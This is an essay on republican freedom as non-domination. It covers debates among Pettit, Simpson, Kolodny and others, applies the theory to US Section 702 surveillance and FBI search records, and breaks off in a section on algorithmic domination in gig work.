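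Suppose the city assumes that all its inspectors are corrupt. It records their phone calls, docks their pay for every complaint and gives them a bonus for every violation they find. A corrupt inspector will be more careful about taking bribes. But an honest inspector, who used to ask whether a stall was safe, now has a reason to ask which report will earn her the most. She may resent the suspicion, or conclude that most of her colleagues are cheating. Inspectors who used to report one another's mistakes may start to hide them, and public-spirited people may look for other work.

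Economists' experiments give this argument some support. Payments and penalties sometimes weaken people's sense of duty and sometimes strengthen it, depending partly on what people think they imply.

Pettit therefore designs first for officials who are willing to do the job properly. He would look for useful screens before turning to sanctions, and would start with sanctions that an honest person could accept as fair, such as credit for good work and embarrassment for bad work. He would keep severe penalties for officials whom milder measures do not stop.

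This approach is consistent with the republican aim that people should not depend on anyone's good will, because the severe penalties remain available and citizens are not relying on honesty alone. It suits some offices better than others. A city can risk giving a food inspector a warning, but it would be reckless to wait for a second offence from a general who is plotting a coup. Whoever operates a screen can also misuse it. For example, a mayor who decides which candidates are suitable for the licensing committee can keep his critics off it.

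### Do legislators have too much power for citizens to control?

Dzoba accepts Pettit's definition of popular control but argues that the institutions Pettit recommends cannot deliver it. He relies on Pettit's 2008 point that control depends on people's relative positions. For example, if you hire a lawyer to use against me and I hire one just as good, you gain no power over me.

By this standard, an equal vote is worth rather little. Legislators decide which bills to consider, shape them and vote on them, while ordinary citizens can only try to influence legislators and replace them at the next election. Wealthy people find it easier to win seats. Donors can offer campaign money or threaten hostile publicity, and legislators can hide corruption from the voters who would punish it. Dzoba thinks Pettit's independent commissions could make matters worse, because lobbyists can still reach commissioners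 but voters cannot remove them.

To spread legislative seats more widely, Dzoba would consider lotteries, eligibility rules that favour people who are not wealthy, and term limits. He cites Pennsylvania's constitutional reformers of the late eighteenth century, who wanted annual elections and a limit of four consecutive terms. He would also let voters recall legislators mid-term, reject laws by referendum and propose laws. He expects Pettit to object that recall would create permanent suspicion of representatives, much as Hume's maxim might. Dzoba replies that greater accountability may improve people's opinion of their representatives, though he calls the evidence rudimentary.

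The best republican reply is that someone can have more influence than you without dominating you. While Bob keeps the key to Andrea's alcohol cupboard, he has far more say over it than she does, but he keeps the key on her terms. Legislators can likewise have more influence than voters without dominating them, if they hold it on terms that the voters can enforce. No citizen has to match a legislator's resources alone, because rival parties, reporters, auditors and courts also watch her, and together they may know more and have more power than she does.

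This reply answers the claim that control requires equal positions, but it does not show that real legislators hold their power on the citizens' terms. Andrea knows who has her key, whereas a voter may never learn that a donor wrote a clause in a tax bill. If the parties and newspapers depend on the same donors, or cannot understand what the legislators are doing, Dzoba is right that the citizens lack control. Citizens would have even more trouble checking an agent more capable than any of them.

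Pettit could adopt some of Dzoba's remedies, because he has said that he is less committed to his model of institutions than to the theory behind it. In the 2024 draft, he suggests that citizens could control the constitutional framework through referendums that they start themselves, with protection against lobbies. But the remedies have risks. Money can influence a referendum as well as an election, and term limits may remove legislators just as they have learned enough to contradict a lobbyist. Voters could use a recall to remove a councillor who takes bribes, but they could also remove one who defends Leila if most of them want to keep newcomers out of the trade.

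## Whether a people able to check the state dominates its members

Thomas Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, turns the worry that citizens could misuse their power over officials into an argument that Pettit's ideal defeats itself. A government dominates all of its people if they are too weak to resist it. But if they are strong enough to resist it, they can also overpower any one of their own members, so they dominate one another.

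### From resisting a government to attacking a neighbour

The argument runs as follows.

1. People are free only if something outside the will of those who could interfere with them holds those others back. Kindness and moral principle do not count, because a person can abandon them.
2. Everyone has to live under a state, and a state can interfere with any of its citizens.
3. The state therefore needs a check outside its own will, and in the end only the people can provide one, by being ready to resist.
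4. No citizen can overcome a state alone, and the people have no procedure of their own for making decisions. Their power to resist is what many separate individuals could do if they acted together.
5. If that is a real power, then any other people who could act together also have a real power, even before they organise.
6. Every individual lives among people who could harm her by acting together. Anyone who might protect her could join them, so only their own restraint holds them back.
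7. By premise 1, she is therefore unfree. Someone who replies that unorganised people have no real power has to give up the check in premise 3, and then the state makes her unfree.

Simpson rejects the conclusion that everyone is unfree, so he concludes that premise 1 must be wrong. That premise is Pettit's reason for calling the kindly master's slave unfree.

Premise 5 is the crucial step, because it moves from a power that republicans need to one that they fear. Simpson supports it with an example of Pettit's, in which holidaymakers on a beach form a human chain to reach a swimmer in trouble. Before anyone has linked arms, somebody shouts, "Can we save him?" The right answer is yes, although no one there could do it alone. A people can overthrow a government in the same sense.

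Simpson then imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could together overpower him. If one is hostile and the other two are kind, the slave is at the mercy of each kind master, who could ruin him by joining the hostile one. If all three are kind, two of them would have to turn hostile to ruin him. He argues that the slave is still unfree, since he would be wise to flatter all three and they hold back only because they choose to.

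In a more realistic example, a Dalit, a member of the castes once called "untouchable", draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he can fight off one attacker, but if an angry Brahmin looks for help, the Dalit's safety depends on the bystanders. Now suppose every villager comes to reject the caste system, and he draws water without thinking of danger. Most people would say he has become free. But only the villagers' convictions have changed, and convictions don't count under premise 1.

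### What it takes to act together

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept most of this argument but reject premise 5. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Two people who live nearby would each like to attack her, but could succeed only together. They can't do it unless each knows what the other wants and both know of a way to go about it, such as a place to meet. Finding out what the other wants is risky, because a man who asks his neighbours to join him in an assault will probably ask one who doesn't want to take part.

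People are a "capable" team, in their terms, if they would know how to act together as soon as they wanted to. A Black customer who entered a café in the American South in the early twentieth century could face such a team even where no rule kept him out. The white customers all knew that if one of them told him to leave, the others would help force him out, so he was unfree even if they let him stay.

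| Who could interfere | What would have to change | By Simpson's argument | By Lovett and Pettit's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kindly master | One mind | Unfree | Unfree |
| Three kindly masters who know how to act together | Two minds | Unfree | Unfree |
| Three kindly masters who have never discussed it | Two minds, and they would have to talk | Unfree | At risk, but not yet unfree |
| The café's white customers | One mind | Unfree | Unfree |
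| Strangers near the jogger's route | Two minds, and they would have to find each other | Unfree | Free |

The same distinction applies to the people as a whole. Citizens can resist a government if protesters expect others to back them and civic groups know how to organise. Memories of successful protests help by showing what works. None of this helps someone raise a mob against a random individual, and citizens who care enough to defend a constitution would probably oppose the attempt.

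This reply has the odd implication that the three masters do not dominate the slave if they have never discussed the matter, even though they could arrange to do so in a short conversation. Lovett and Pettit accept this. They say that the slave has reason to fear a power the masters may soon acquire, which differs from fearing one they already have, but it is hard to see why the slave should care about the difference.

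The word "random" also matters, since mobs seldom choose their victims at random. Members of a hated minority may live among people who already want to harm them, know that others want to as well, and know what to do. So the reply shows that the danger falls mainly on certain groups, not that the people at large are harmless. This conclusion is more believable than Simpson's claim that the danger makes everyone, including kings and generals, unfree.

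### Votes, referendums and neglect

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit adds a distinction between groups that can make a new plan for whatever danger arises, such as a local council, and groups that can act together only through a few set drills, such as a team of lifeguards on a beach. He thinks the people are like the lifeguards. They can vote, sue and protest against a government, but they have no established way of acting together to attack an individual. Similarly, drivers who all keep to the rules of the road have no joint plan for attacking cyclists.

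The philosopher Niko Kolodny objected that the people would not need such a plan, because they could stop checking the state and let it do the harm for them. Pettit replies that a plan for checking the state does not give people a plan to stop checking it, just as drivers who follow the rules of the road have no plan for abandoning them together.

But people can neglect newcomers without a shared plan. If most people in Leila's city don't care what happens to newcomers, each can stay at home without expecting others to do the same. No one has conspired against her, so Pettit can fairly deny that the people dominate her. She is still unfree, because nothing stops the council from treating her as it likes.

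Democratic procedures can also give people a plan for harming a minority. If Leila's opponents put the ten-year residence rule to a referendum, every voter will know the date, the wording and which box to mark. They can follow that plan as easily as lifeguards follow a drill. To prevent this, a republican would have to keep some questions off the ballot or let a court overturn the result, and so rely again on insulated laws and separate bodies.

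Dispersing power among citizens can help here, because one successful challenge may stop an abuse, whereas harming someone by law usually requires several bodies to cooperate. Suppose a union, a newspaper, a legal charity, a church and an opposition party each have a 60 per cent chance of stopping a serious abuse by the government. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

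1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99,

or about 99 per cent. Now suppose that a hostile majority wants to ruin Leila and has to win over the council, the permit office and the court. If it has a 30 per cent chance with each, again independently, its chance of winning over all three is 0.3³, or about 3 per cent. The same citizens can thus be strong against their government and weak against one another.

A widespread prejudice would undermine this protection by making the council, the office and the court fail at the same time, and it might also silence the union and the newspaper. A mob can also act without anyone's approval.

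### How hard interference would be

Simpson could also object that 3 per cent is not zero. Dispersal makes harming someone harder but not impossible, so it meets his objection only if the added difficulty reduces domination. Pettit thinks it does, because he holds that domination comes in degrees.

Simpson regards this as the hardest reply to argue against. He answers that groups can easily attack an individual and do grave harm. He thinks readers in rich, stable countries underestimate the danger because they rarely see people act together spontaneously. He was writing in Ahmedabad, an Indian city where people still remembered anti-Muslim riots from years before.

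He is right about the harm, but how easily a group can attack varies enormously from place to place. It helps to split the risk into two parts:

chance of interference = chance that someone tries × chance that the attempt succeeds.

In an invented example, a kindly master has a 1 per cent chance of turning on his slave this year, and would certainly succeed. A hostile neighbour has a 10 per cent chance of attacking, but locks, witnesses and police would stop nine attempts in ten. The risk of interference is 1 per cent in both cases, so someone who cared only about that risk would treat them alike. Lovett and Pettit want protection that would work if a powerful person turned hostile, however unlikely that is, and by that standard the slave is far worse off.

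Better character makes people less likely to attempt an attack, while courts, police and separate powers mainly make an attempt less likely to succeed. Republicans can therefore count these institutions as protection without relying on the goodwill of a potential attacker. But the institutions can't rule out a successful attack, and the protection still depends on whether police officers and witnesses do their duty.

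Pettit has suggested that social norms might protect people without anyone deciding to protect them, because we disapprove of wrongdoers automatically and wrongdoers dislike disapproval. Simpson replies that disapproval does not stop every thief or murderer, so someone has to choose to impose real penalties. He adds that "perhaps machines may become sources of unintentional protection", but that people are not. He concludes that freedom depends partly on civic virtue, the willingness of citizens and leaders not to wrong others even when they could.

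Republicans should accept his argument that no society can satisfy premise 1 if it demands protection that depends on nobody's will at any point. A weaker version of the premise still distinguishes a kindly master's slave from a citizen under good laws. The slave can lose everything if one person changes his mind, whereas the citizen is safe unless many people in different positions fail at once.

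### The general with the missiles

Gerald Gaus, a liberal political philosopher, raised a related objection in 2003. He imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s and maintained them as a hobby. The general never used them, and the people within range had never heard of him. Gaus accepted that these people were less secure than they thought. But he found it absurd to say that the general made them less free, or that they became freer when the general gave up the missiles.

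The political theorist Paul Sagar has made the same point about markets. OPEC, the oil exporters' group, could raise its prices sharply whenever it chose, but it would be strange to say that this possibility makes everyone in the world unfree.

Pettit's distinction between an existing power and one that might arise does not help, because the general already has his missiles and, unlike the jogger's neighbours, does not need to recruit anyone. Lovett has argued that domination requires a social relationship in which people take account of one another's likely actions. The general would then not count as dominating anyone, but neither would someone who could secretly manipulate the choices of people who had never heard of him.

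Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, accepts the conclusion that Gaus thought absurd, that the general and OPEC both make people unfree. Bryan treats such cases as diagnostic tests of a society's protections. The general can threaten the world because governments regulate weapons loosely and enforce international law badly. Some countries' defences might stop his missiles, so their citizens are less exposed to him. Governments could reduce the danger by tracking old weapons and cooperating across borders.

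For Bryan, possible interference counts as a threat only if it is deliberate, which excludes earthquakes, and would endanger someone's standing as a citizen. It must also be possible in a society fairly close to the present one, which excludes worlds with different laws of nature or a different human psychology.

A republican can use these limits to decide which dangers to examine, but not how much protection is enough, and Bryan does not try to draw an exact boundary. Pettit's eyeball test is not much help either, because nobody is in a position to look the general in the eye. Another possible threshold is fear. In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Laborde (2024) considers members of racial and sexual minorities who fear rogue police officers or harassers, and concludes, with qualifications, that believing themselves unfree makes them so. A fear threshold would separate the general, who frightens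 nobody, from more pressing threats, but it would also clear any power that stayed secret.

Diagnosis works better for comparing arrangements. Suppose the government seizes the missiles and requires two officers at separate sites to turn their keys at the same moment. One officer can no longer launch them after a change of heart. A third key would make a launch harder still, but it would also increase the risk that the system fails when the country needs it. How many people are enough depends on what is at stake. One honest clerk may be enough for a food stall, while three officers may be too few for a missile. Republicans would want the people exposed to the danger to help decide how many are enough.

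Bryan admits that this creates a tension with popular control. Protection against distant threats may require international rules that leave citizens with less to decide at home. A country that had to clear every change in its energy policy with a global regulator might be safer from OPEC but more vulnerable to domination by the regulator.

### Being placed below others

Kolodny thinks republicans run into such problems because they have misdescribed their complaint. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that the deeper complaint is about being placed below another person in a social hierarchy. A slave stands below his master, but the people within range of Gaus's missiles have no dealings with the general and do not stand below him. A crowd of equals is not anyone's superior either.

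According to the review *The Pecking Order* (Wilson, 2024), Kolodny's main example is an idealised state that gives everyone the goods and safety they are owed and uses force only when it is justified. Its members could still object that some of them give orders to the rest. Kolodny argues that a claim against inferiority explains this objection, while an interest in living better and a right against force do not. He uses similar arguments about discrimination and other topics, and describes the case as cumulative in an interview (Kolodny, 2024), so it is better to consider several of these arguments before deciding.

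Not every hierarchy is objectionable on this account. A hierarchy matters less if it is brief, easy to leave or limited in scope, or if the people in it are equals elsewhere. Officials should have no more discretion than their work requires, and everyone should have an equal opportunity to influence what officials do.

Pettit replies that domination and inferiority are different complaints, and that examples like slavery cannot show which is deeper because slavery involves both. He also argues that inferiority, as Kolodny defines it, depends too much on attitudes. On that definition, one person's greater power subordinates another only if the stronger party uses or welcomes it, or the weaker party submits to it. If Torvald regrets the power the law gives him over Nora and never uses it, and she does not defer to him, he has not subordinated her. On Pettit's view, she remains unfree until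 the law changes. Pettit adds that Kolodny's account would let us blame weak people for submitting.

This is a good objection to the part of Kolodny's theory that concerns one person's power over another. But Kolodny also objects to unequal regard, where some people get more respect or consideration than others for no good reason. A marriage law that ranks husbands above wives may lead shopkeepers, bankers and judges to treat Nora as inferior, whatever Torvald feels about it. Kolodny could therefore object to the law even if the marriage is happy.

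*Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny 2025) describes a criminal code that separates the two views more clearly. The punishments it announces for assaults on white people are harsher and more condemnatory than those for assaults on Black people, but both deter attackers equally well. Black citizens are therefore as safe as white ones, and no one has gained any power over them. A view concerned only with domination gives them no complaint against the code, but on Kolodny's view it wrongs them by publicly treating them as less important.

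Almost everyone would agree with Kolodny about this code. A republican could condemn it too, perhaps because the law should treat citizens alike, but not because it subjects anyone to a master. The republican view does better when no individual holds the superior position. Kolodny holds that a person can be inferior only to another person, so to object that an organisation makes people inferior, he has to find superiors among the people behind it. Pettit can object to the organisation's own power, whoever those people are.

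Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, defends a position between the two, which the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke developed. On this account, a mugger who catches someone alone in a park does not dominate him, because the mugger's power disappears as soon as a passer-by turns up. A man who attacks a woman in a society whose norms favour men does dominate her, because his power comes from the way the society works. This account would count the white customers in the café as dominators but not the jogger's neighbours, which seems right. But it also implies that nobody dominates the mugger's victim even while he is held at gunpoint, which seems counterintuitive. Kolodny replies that Gädeke's theory is really about hierarchy, and calls the republican idea an "unstable amalgam" of two concerns, protection from invasion and objection to rank.

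He may be right that republicans have combined two ideas, but a public institution can fail people in either way. A government would be unjust if it protected everyone equally but insulted some of them, or if it treated everyone with respect but kept the power to ruin them.

### Better or worse

If the Dalit's neighbours have given up their prejudice but nothing else in the village has changed, he is safe only while their new convictions last. Suppose the local police then start reporting to officials in a distant town, a court there hears complaints and a newspaper covers its cases. Renewed hatred in the village would no longer be enough to put him at his neighbours' mercy, because it would also have to spread to people who have little to do with them.

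He would still be in danger if the whole country turned against his caste, since the police, judges and reporters would come from that country. The three conditions and contestation can make him freer, but they cannot put him entirely out of other people's power, so no state can fully meet Pettit's standard. Some states come much closer than others, depending on how many people would have to turn hostile or do nothing, how independently they decide, and whether anyone could stop them in time.

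## Mass surveillance judged by the three conditions

Any state that defends people against one another needs information about them. Police in a distant town, for example, can protect a villager from his neighbours only if they find out what the neighbours are planning. Intelligence agencies can now collect such information on an enormous scale. But stored messages can reveal a love affair or a reporter's source as well as a murder plot, so the agencies that hold them gain power over the people they protect.

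### Why being watchable reduces freedom

An official who secretly reads your email has not yet interfered with your choices, because you still have every option you had before. Liberals who define freedom as non-interference therefore usually object to surveillance in the name of privacy. *How to be free when the state is watching?* (Horňanová, 2024) sets out their case. People decide how much to tell a friend, a boss or a doctor, and these decisions help make the relationships different. Surveillance takes these decisions away from them. It also discourages them from voicing opinions they would share only with friends.

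Horňanová thinks the republican account explains more, because it holds that a state's capacity to watch people can make them unfree even if the state never uses it. Hoye and Monaghan (2015), in *Surveillance, Freedom and the Republic*, also prefer the republican account, but add that surveillance has outgrown the institutions republicans rely on to control power. The philosopher John Danaher reconstructed their argument in a 2017 essay for the IEET.

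Danaher compares people under surveillance to Nora in *A Doll's House*, who keeps Torvald's good will by staying within the limits he expects of a banker's wife. An agency that stores people's messages may leave nearly everyone alone, but it could use the messages to put someone on a watchlist or ruin a career. Hoye and Monaghan say that mass surveillance "demands the universal ingratiation of citizens", who learn to avoid whatever might look suspicious.

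Surveillance doesn't make everyone censor themselves, since plenty of people know about it and still write what they please. The republican case against surveillance doesn't depend on such a universal effect, because a slave who feels carefree still has a master. But it must show that watching people gives someone power over them. As Danaher points out, hardly anyone would worry about data sent to a distant galaxy, where no one could ever use it to govern. So whether a database exposes people to domination depends on who can search it, what they can do with the results and who could stop them.

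### How surveillance weakens the usual remedies

Hoye and Monaghan complain that people under surveillance must follow rules "barely expressed in law". Secret rules have the same defect as King Rex's private language. Officials may follow them exactly, but nobody outside can tell. Automatic collection adds a problem of timing. Danaher describes institutions that collect everything they can, with no purpose in mind, and hope software will find useful patterns later. An official who chooses a purpose after collecting the data can choose it to fit a particular person, unlike someone who writes a rule in advance.

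Dividing power also works less well against mass surveillance. Hoye and Monaghan call surveillance power "transversal", meaning it cuts across the boundaries between institutions. A phone company may collect records for billing, an intelligence agency may copy them, and the police may search the copy. These bodies add to one another's knowledge, whereas Pettit expects separate bodies to restrain one another. Government agencies can also buy personal information from data brokers, companies that collect and resell it. Campaigners want Congress to close this "loophole", according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

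Hoye and Monaghan conclude that when surveillance is cheap enough for anyone to do, competition between institutions increases domination. Danaher tends to agree, but notes that advocates of "sousveillance", in which citizens watch those who govern them, believe the opposite. Each side is right about some cases. Filming an arrest can restrain a police officer because viewers can identify the officer and a court can punish misconduct, but bystanders can't film a database search.

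Mass surveillance makes contestation harder because people cannot tell whom to challenge. Leila knew which office had refused her permit, but a traveller whom border guards keep pulling aside may never learn which agency flagged her, or why. Hoye and Monaghan go further and call surveillance "functionally agentless", because so many secret and overlapping bodies take part that no individual matters much. They think republicans must therefore recognise domination without a dominator. Danaher is unconvinced, since Pettit already counts organisations as agents. Danaher seems right, at least about intelligence agencies. An agency has a director, a budget and lawyers, so someone is in charge even if outsiders cannot identify the agency.

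Openness alone would not solve these problems. Hall's *A Republican Critique of Transparency* criticises the idea that people should trust a government that is open about how it watches them, even if they have no say in the rules. Learning about a power they cannot change may only make them more cautious.

Hoye and Monaghan suggest two responses: a dedicated "surveillance antipower" to take the offensive, and stronger protection of privacy as a defence.

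### How Section 702 works

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a demanding test of their argument, because it has many checks and the government publishes figures about it. It grew out of surveillance that President George W. Bush secretly ordered after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2007 Congress passed a temporary law to authorise such surveillance, and in 2008 it replaced that law with Section 702. This was progress by the empire-of-law condition, since people can read and criticise a statute.

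The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) explains that each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification. The certification states what kinds of intelligence the agencies will seek, such as information about terrorism or foreign governments, and sets rules for choosing targets, searching the results and handling what they find. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves these rules or demands changes. The agencies then choose targets without asking the court to approve each one, and American phone, email and cloud companies must hand over the targets' communications.

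Every target must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence lists about 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. The oversight board has long maintained, fairly, that this is not "bulk" collection, because agencies select each target individually. That makes Section 702 a milder case than the indiscriminate surveillance Hoye and Monaghan had in mind.

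But when a target exchanges messages with an American (here including permanent residents), the agencies get those messages too. The law bars them from targeting the American, but it lets them search the stored messages for the American's name or email address without a warrant. Most of the political argument is about these searches.

| Who can check the programme | What they can do | Main weakness |
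|---|---|---|
| Congress | Change the law, or let it expire | Court procedures bar its observers from taking notes and limit what they may tell colleagues |
| The surveillance court | Approve or reject the yearly rules | Does not approve individual targets or searches |
| Outside lawyers whom the court appoints | Argue against the government | Have no client who can tell them what happened |
| Justice Department and FBI auditors | Review every recorded FBI search for an American | Belong to the same branch of government as the searchers |
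| The oversight board | Investigate and publish reports | Lacked the members to vote on its 2026 report, which is the work of its staff |
| Communications companies | Challenge an order in the surveillance court | The data belong to their customers, who are not told |
| The person whose messages the agencies hold | Challenge the evidence if prosecuted | Usually never finds out |

Some of these checks have worked. In 2025 the court's appointed lawyers warned that a new programme against drug trafficking would expose more information about Americans when the agencies vetted foreign travellers. The government then limited what it could pass on. In 2017 agencies stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, and Congress banned the practice in 2024.

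### What the search figures show

The FBI's record on Section 702 searches was poor for years. It ran more than 70,000 searches in March 2017 for security reviews of people who needed access to its buildings, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. In 2020 and early 2021, its analysts ran more than 278,000 searches that broke its own standards.

In the first half of 2021, the FBI made about 3.2 million searches for Americans. One employee made almost all of them in a few large batches, while looking for possible victims of Russian hacking. The purpose was good, but Gowder judges a discretionary power partly by how easily one official can use it, and this power let one official search for millions of people.

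That summer the FBI changed its search software, which had included Section 702 data by default, so that agents had to ask for the data. It also began to require a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. Both changes were screens in Pettit's terms. Searches for Americans fell by 93 per cent in the second half of the year, though much of the fall came from the end of the hacking searches.

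Congress wrote many of the FBI's reforms into law in 2024 and added others. Someone must now approve each search for an American in advance, and auditors at the FBI and the Justice Department review it afterwards. The FBI used 119,383 search terms for Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. In the year after the 2024 law passed, 98.66 per cent of the searches followed the rules. At the 2025 volume, the other 1.34 per cent would be about a hundred faulty searches a year.

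These are improvements, but the auditors could review only the searches that the FBI's software recorded. Since 2014, a filter in one FBI system had let agents pick someone who had been in contact with a target and read that person's messages. The software did not record this as a new search or prompt them for a reason. Justice Department lawyers noticed the problem on a visit to a field office in August 2024 and decided in February 2025 that each use of the filter was a search. The FBI switched the filter off, rebuilt it and switched it on again.

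The oversight board's staff think the filter did little harm, because it nearly always showed agents part of what an earlier search had already found. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, told Congress in January 2026 that nobody knows how many such searches took place or how many broke the rules (Goitein). Both can be right, because the staff are estimating the harm done, while Goitein is asking whether anyone could have stopped an agent who meant harm. For ten years, there was largely no way to stop one. As with the false measurement in the permit office's file, adding reviewers does not help if they all rely on the same incomplete log.

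The problem extended beyond that filter. In March 2026 the surveillance court ordered intelligence agencies to re-engineer their filter tools, according to government talking points described in The American Prospect (2026). The court's opinion was still secret in early December, so Congress debated the law for months without a public account of its latest known defect.

FBI searches for politicians, journalists, religious figures and their organisations rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, which also bears directly on non-manipulability. The FBI's deputy director must approve searches for political figures and journalists. The FBI attributed the increase to "significant operational need" and better training, but said it had not formally studied the reasons. The searches may all have been proper, for instance to warn people whom foreign hackers had attacked, but outsiders cannot tell whether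 any were used to spy on opponents.

### The defendant who found out too late

The police arrested a permanent resident named Hasbajrami in 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey, on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a fifteen-year sentence. The government revealed only when he was in prison that some of its evidence derived from Section 702. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), he then withdrew his plea, lost a motion to exclude the evidence, pleaded guilty again and appealed. The appeals court held that collecting his messages was lawful but that searching them later raised a separate constitutional question, and it sent the case back.

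In February 2025 a district judge became the first to hold that such searches generally require a warrant. The agents had searched over many months, so they had time to get one. But the judge allowed the evidence because in 2011 the agents had reasonably believed they were following the law. A second appeal was pending in March 2026. The surveillance court had reached the opposite conclusion about warrants in 2024.

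The constitutional ban on unreasonable searches is the kind of basic law that the counter-majoritarian condition protects. Yet Hasbajrami did not get a ruling that the government had violated it until more than thirteen years after his arrest, and he could seek one only because the government had prosecuted him and eventually told him about the surveillance. In 2025 the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain information from foreign intelligence surveillance. People who never face charges have even less chance of getting such a ruling. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to.

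### A law that expired and surveillance that continued

Section 702 has always had an expiry date, which reverses the usual advantage of those who want to keep an old law. Its supporters must assemble a majority again to renew it, so they have to bargain. The reforms of 2024 came about this way.

In April 2026 Congress twice extended the law for a few weeks. In June the House refused another extension, and the law expired on 12 June for the first time since 2008. Collection continued because existing authorisations remain valid until they run out, and the court had approved a new one-year certification in March that lasts until 17 March 2027. After that, the agencies would generally need an individual court order for each target, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Two senior senators have asked the administration to prepare an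 executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Part of the programme could then rest on a president's order instead of a statute, as it did when it began.

Congress had not restored the law by early December 2026. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters in both parties hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform it. If the law were attached to that bill, legislators would have to vote on surveillance and military spending together, so voters would struggle to hold anyone responsible for either.

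Democratic support for renewing Section 702 had collapsed in the spring, when Donald Trump chose Bill Pulte to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Pulte is the housing official whose accusation began the attempt to remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve. By law, the director of national intelligence must have "extensive national security expertise", as an article on Techdirt points out. But his appointment did not change Section 702 itself. The Democrats who changed their minds had been relying on the character of whoever ran the agencies, and republican theorists would say they should have worried sooner.

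### What better rules could repair

Several of these failures come from the way Congress and the agencies designed the system. A warrant requirement would mean that an agent needed approval from a judge outside the executive branch to read an American's messages. Congress could require the government to publish the surveillance court's opinions, with names and methods removed, before any vote on renewal. The March 2025 opinion took six months to appear (ODNI). The government could also notify people some years after a search, once no investigation or source remained at risk, so that they could go to court without first being prosecuted.

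These repairs would have drawbacks. Agents often search for a name at the start of an inquiry, before they have the evidence that a warrant requires. The Justice Department thinks some agents already avoid legitimate searches because they dislike the paperwork or fear punishment for a mistake. Pettit's warning about sanctions applies here. Exceptions for emergencies and for searches that protect victims would help.

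A warrant requirement would also do nothing for foreigners, who are the programme's only targets. They cannot vote in American elections, and some of their protections rest on a 2022 executive order that a president could revoke. Pettit's demand for an equal share in control does little for them, because it concerns a state's own citizens.

### What comes with the capacity itself

Other dangers would remain even under excellent rules. Stored messages outlast the officials who collected them and their promises, so a later government could change the search rules and read old messages for a purpose nobody had in mind when the agencies gathered them.

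The agencies can also collect the emails of the people who are supposed to restrain them. The 2024 law requires the FBI to tell congressional leaders when it searches for a member of Congress, but the FBI director can waive the requirement. Judges, reporters and auditors, like Cook, have mortgages and other private papers. An agency that can search for damaging material about any of them can disable several checks at once, which is the best evidence for Hoye and Monaghan's claim that surveillance cuts across divided power. Some secrecy is also unavoidable, because a terrorist who learns that someone is reading his messages will stop sending them.

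The only sure way to reduce these dangers is to reduce the capacity for surveillance, by collecting less data, deleting it sooner or encrypting it. With end-to-end encryption, a company cannot read its customers' messages, so it cannot hand over their contents even if the law requires it to, although it may still hold records of who contacted whom.

But a smaller capacity would also protect fewer people. According to the oversight board's staff, Section 702 helped to stop an attack on a concert in Europe and to disrupt kidnapping and assassination plots by foreign states. Someone a foreign government plans to kidnap is at the mercy of its agents, so a state that finds those agents in time makes that person freer. However, the public cannot check most of these cases, which come largely from agencies that want to keep the power. The cases also don't show what the agencies could have learned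 by other means. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, said that the law's expiry was clearly not a "horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any avoidable risk (Michigan Public (2026)).

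## Automated decisions by agencies and companies

Agencies and companies often use software to decide how to treat the people they hold records about. A program may set a courier's pay, estimate whether an offender will commit another crime, or calculate that someone owes the government money. The software can be simple. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied mainly on dividing a year's income by twenty-six, and it made unlawful demands on more than 400,000 people.

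### Who holds the power when software decides

Suppose a delivery app closes a courier's account overnight because her customer ratings have fallen, and no manager has looked at her case. She has lost her work to a power she couldn't control, but it is less obvious who holds it. It could be the program, the company that wrote it or the company that uses it. She might also blame the laws and markets that left her depending on the app.

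Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, define algorithmic domination as subjection to a dominating power whose operations an algorithm directly determines, at least in part. "Directly" means that instructions can reach the worker without a person interpreting them first. They blame the company's owners and managers, who still hold the power because they chose to install the system and keep it running.

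It is less clear who holds power when a legislator builds machines to govern people and then dies. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) offers a test that could help. A system very likely has power of its own if it can substantially affect people, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. Machines that follow the legislator's fixed rules cannot do otherwise, so they seem more like tools the legislator left running. A system that had learned its own rules and worked too fast for anyone to supervise might pass the test. A delivery app that its owners can rewrite at any time is still their tool, because they control it.

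Other republicans reply that naming the bosses leaves out most of the explanation, because the courier's position would be the same if her manager resigned. She can quit, but she has to work for somebody, and the next app may offer the same terms. In many countries the law treats her as an independent contractor, with no minimum wage, sick pay or protection from dismissal.

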